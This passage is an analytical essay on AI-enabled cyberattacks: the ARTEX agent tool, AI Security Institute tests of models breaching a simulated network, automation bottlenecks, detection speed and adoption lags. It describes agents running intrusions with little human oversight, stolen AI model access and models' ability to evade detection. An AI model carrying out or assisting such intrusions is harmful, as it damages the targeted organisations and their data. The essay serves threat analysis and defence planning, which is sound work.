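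Attackers are already trying to get around the cash-out limit. Greig reports that Amazon found groups using ARTEX to steal access to AI models and then using the stolen access to run more thefts. Thieves don't need a money mule to use what they steal, but they do need one to take out a profit. Amazon also found a campaign that used live deepfakes against the identity checks of cryptocurrency exchanges. Those checks make it harder for launderers to open accounts, so a method that defeats them could increase how much money criminals can cash out.

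Spies and saboteurs have no money to collect. The table gives rough judgements of what remains to be done after the break-in.

| Aim | Work after the break-in | What may still limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | Collect and launder money | Laundering capacity, victims who refuse to pay |
| Espionage | Copy and read the stolen material | Finding the useful parts |
| Sabotage | Damage the right system | Fear of retaliation, few people who want to do it |

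AI can help with most of the tasks in the espionage row because language models read quickly. Sabotage is limited mainly by the attacker's motives and the consequences of attacking, which a more capable agent does not change. It is therefore reasonable to claim that the difficulty of cashing out will limit the harm from ransomware gangs, but that difficulty is irrelevant to a hostile state.

### What full automation does to a bottleneck

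In the cost model for fraud, the gains from AI were limited because the gang would still have its other costs even if conversation were free. The same formula gives the most one person could do with an agent if the agent's share of the work took none of that person's time.

| Share of the work AI does | Operations per person, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| 60% | 2.5 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
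| 99% | 100 times |

If Anthropic's estimate that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work is right, the espionage group could have run at most five to ten times as many operations with the same staff. Moving from 90 to 99 per cent would raise that limit from ten times to a hundred. Automating the last few tasks that people do could therefore add more capacity than all the automation so far, and a forecaster who extrapolates from the modest gains of partial automation would miss this increase.

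The jump happens only if no tasks are left for people. In the espionage campaign, people had to check Claude's results because some were made up, and a person who has to check everything is still a bottleneck. The Zero Energy runs had no such person, so they matter more for this question than a higher score on a short task would.

When labour no longer limits an attack, another constraint will. Computing looks cheap. At $168 a run, $10,000 would pay for about 60 attacks like the one on Zero Energy. Vulnerable networks may not run out soon either. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The most likely remaining limit is how quickly defenders detect and block an attack.

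GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run in the AISI results took 5 hours 18 minutes, according to Enter.co's *Ciberataques con inteligencia artificial*, and its median run took 15.4 hours. As a rough estimate, a security team that noticed the attack at the start and stopped it within four hours would have prevented every run from finishing, but a team that took a day would have been too late for more than half of them. The slower team would have stopped more than half of GPT-6 Astra's runs in time, because that model's median run took 42.6 hours.

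This assumes that the attack sets off an alarm at once, which is uncertain. Irregular's scores for evading detection suggest that models are not getting much better at hiding, and Haigh says the AISI tests provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. The FBI is concerned that ARTEX may not need to hide, because its attacks are easy to detect but finish before defenders can coordinate a response. Speed matters most against organisations that respond slowly to an alarm. But if a company would have taken a month to notice a human intruder, it loses the same data whether the theft takes three hours or three days.

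### How long attackers take to adopt agents

Criminals in the Dread forum's banking and laundering communities took 18 months or more to mention AI, but attackers began using ARTEX within weeks of its release. Accounts differ on whether its developer released it in July or August 2026, and the FBI says the first malicious campaigns began by August.

The difference fits the distinction between general tools and crime-specific uses. Security testers and attackers follow much the same steps, so the developer had already done the adapting that a money launderer would have to do himself. Other kinds of crime have fewer legitimate products that do the whole job, so adoption there may stay slow.

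The developer took ARTEX down in October after reports of abuse, but copies and a commercial version kept circulating. By early November, researchers could see more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels on the open internet. Some of these may belong to legitimate testers, and the count misses panels hidden behind firewalls. Even so, removing the original did not end the attacks, so the tool's supply was not limiting them.

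The evidence is stronger for more attacks per group than for new attackers. The FBI says ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise run complex operations, but most of the users companies have named are experienced. Microsoft found hackers linked to China and North Korea among them. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports that the security company CrowdStrike found one Chinese group had breached about 140 targets in 11 days, or about 13 a day. That figure is second-hand and does not show how fast the group worked before. If it is roughly right, it counts against the prediction in SaferAI's cyber models that attempts per offender would never be the largest source of change.

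The crime forum data are not enough to show whether novices have gained from AI. Beginners got almost nothing from it in the CrimeBB data, but those data end in July 2026, about when ARTEX appeared, and never included state hackers. Jamie Bartlett's forecast of a change by October 2026 at the latest looks more plausible than it did from the forums alone, at least for organised attackers.

Limited access to capable models may now cause more of the delay than attackers' habits do. Most ARTEX users connected cheap Chinese models instead of the strongest American ones. The AI Security Institute found that recent open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. Enter.co reports that the NCSC puts the gap at four to six months and expects abilities like Astra's to be openly available during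 2027. If attackers then need only weeks to adopt a model, the safeguards on Astra will have given defenders less than a year of extra time.

### Whether harm will keep lagging

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect a long gap between what models can do and what people do with them, and they argue that defenders can use the same models to find flaws in their own systems. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* makes a similar case, based on attackers' low use of AI in early 2025. The evidence from Irregular and the "familiar techniques" in the FBI and Canadian accounts give this view some support, because known defences should work against known techniques.

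People who think the lag is ending point to how quickly things changed over the past year. CJ Moses, Amazon's chief information security officer, says that tools like ARTEX have moved from experiments to sustained operations with little human involvement. AISI sees no evidence that the acceleration in cyber capability will slow.

In the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Haigh argues that progress in AI changes the risk for every organisation. He thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British companies' networks, though defenders who respond in time would detect the attacks. He doesn't think the AISI result proves that AI can defeat any well-protected organisation. He gives companies the old advice to fix flaws within hours, take outdated systems offline and keep tested backups.

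The two sides disagree more about defenders than about attackers. Organised groups now adopt agents quickly, and the record of fraud by scam compounds would have been a better guide to this than the forums were. The damage reported so far is much less dramatic than the test results. It could stay that way if companies follow Haigh's advice, or rise quickly if they keep taking weeks to fix known flaws.

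| Observation | If harm keeps lagging | If the lag is ending |
|---|---|---|
| Losses after an open-weight model matches Astra | Stay near the earlier trend for a year or more | Rise within months |
| AISI ranges with human defenders | Models mostly fail | Models often finish before defenders react |
| Groups behind new attacks | Mostly known groups, attacking more often | Many with no earlier record |
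| Companies that fix flaws within hours | Suffer far fewer break-ins than others | Suffer nearly as many |
| Ransoms compared with break-ins | Break-ins rise and ransoms don't | Both rise |

Losses after an open-weight model catches up would be the most useful evidence, because analysts can record their forecasts beforehand. They would need to choose how to project the trend in advance, since assuming constant growth in dollars rather than in percentages changed the fraud estimate by billions. The ransom comparison tests the cash-out lesson directly, but it provides no evidence about espionage.

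Counts of reported attacks will be hard to interpret in early 2027. In December 2026 the FBI began a 90-day campaign across all 55 field offices to help companies defend against faster AI attacks (Constantin, 2026). The FBI is urging victims to come forward early, so reports may rise even if attacks don't. Decoy systems avoid this problem because they record attacks whether or not anyone reports them. Amazon's decoys captured ARTEX agents' activity between 3 October and 5 November, and monthly counts from the same decoys would show whether attacks are rising.
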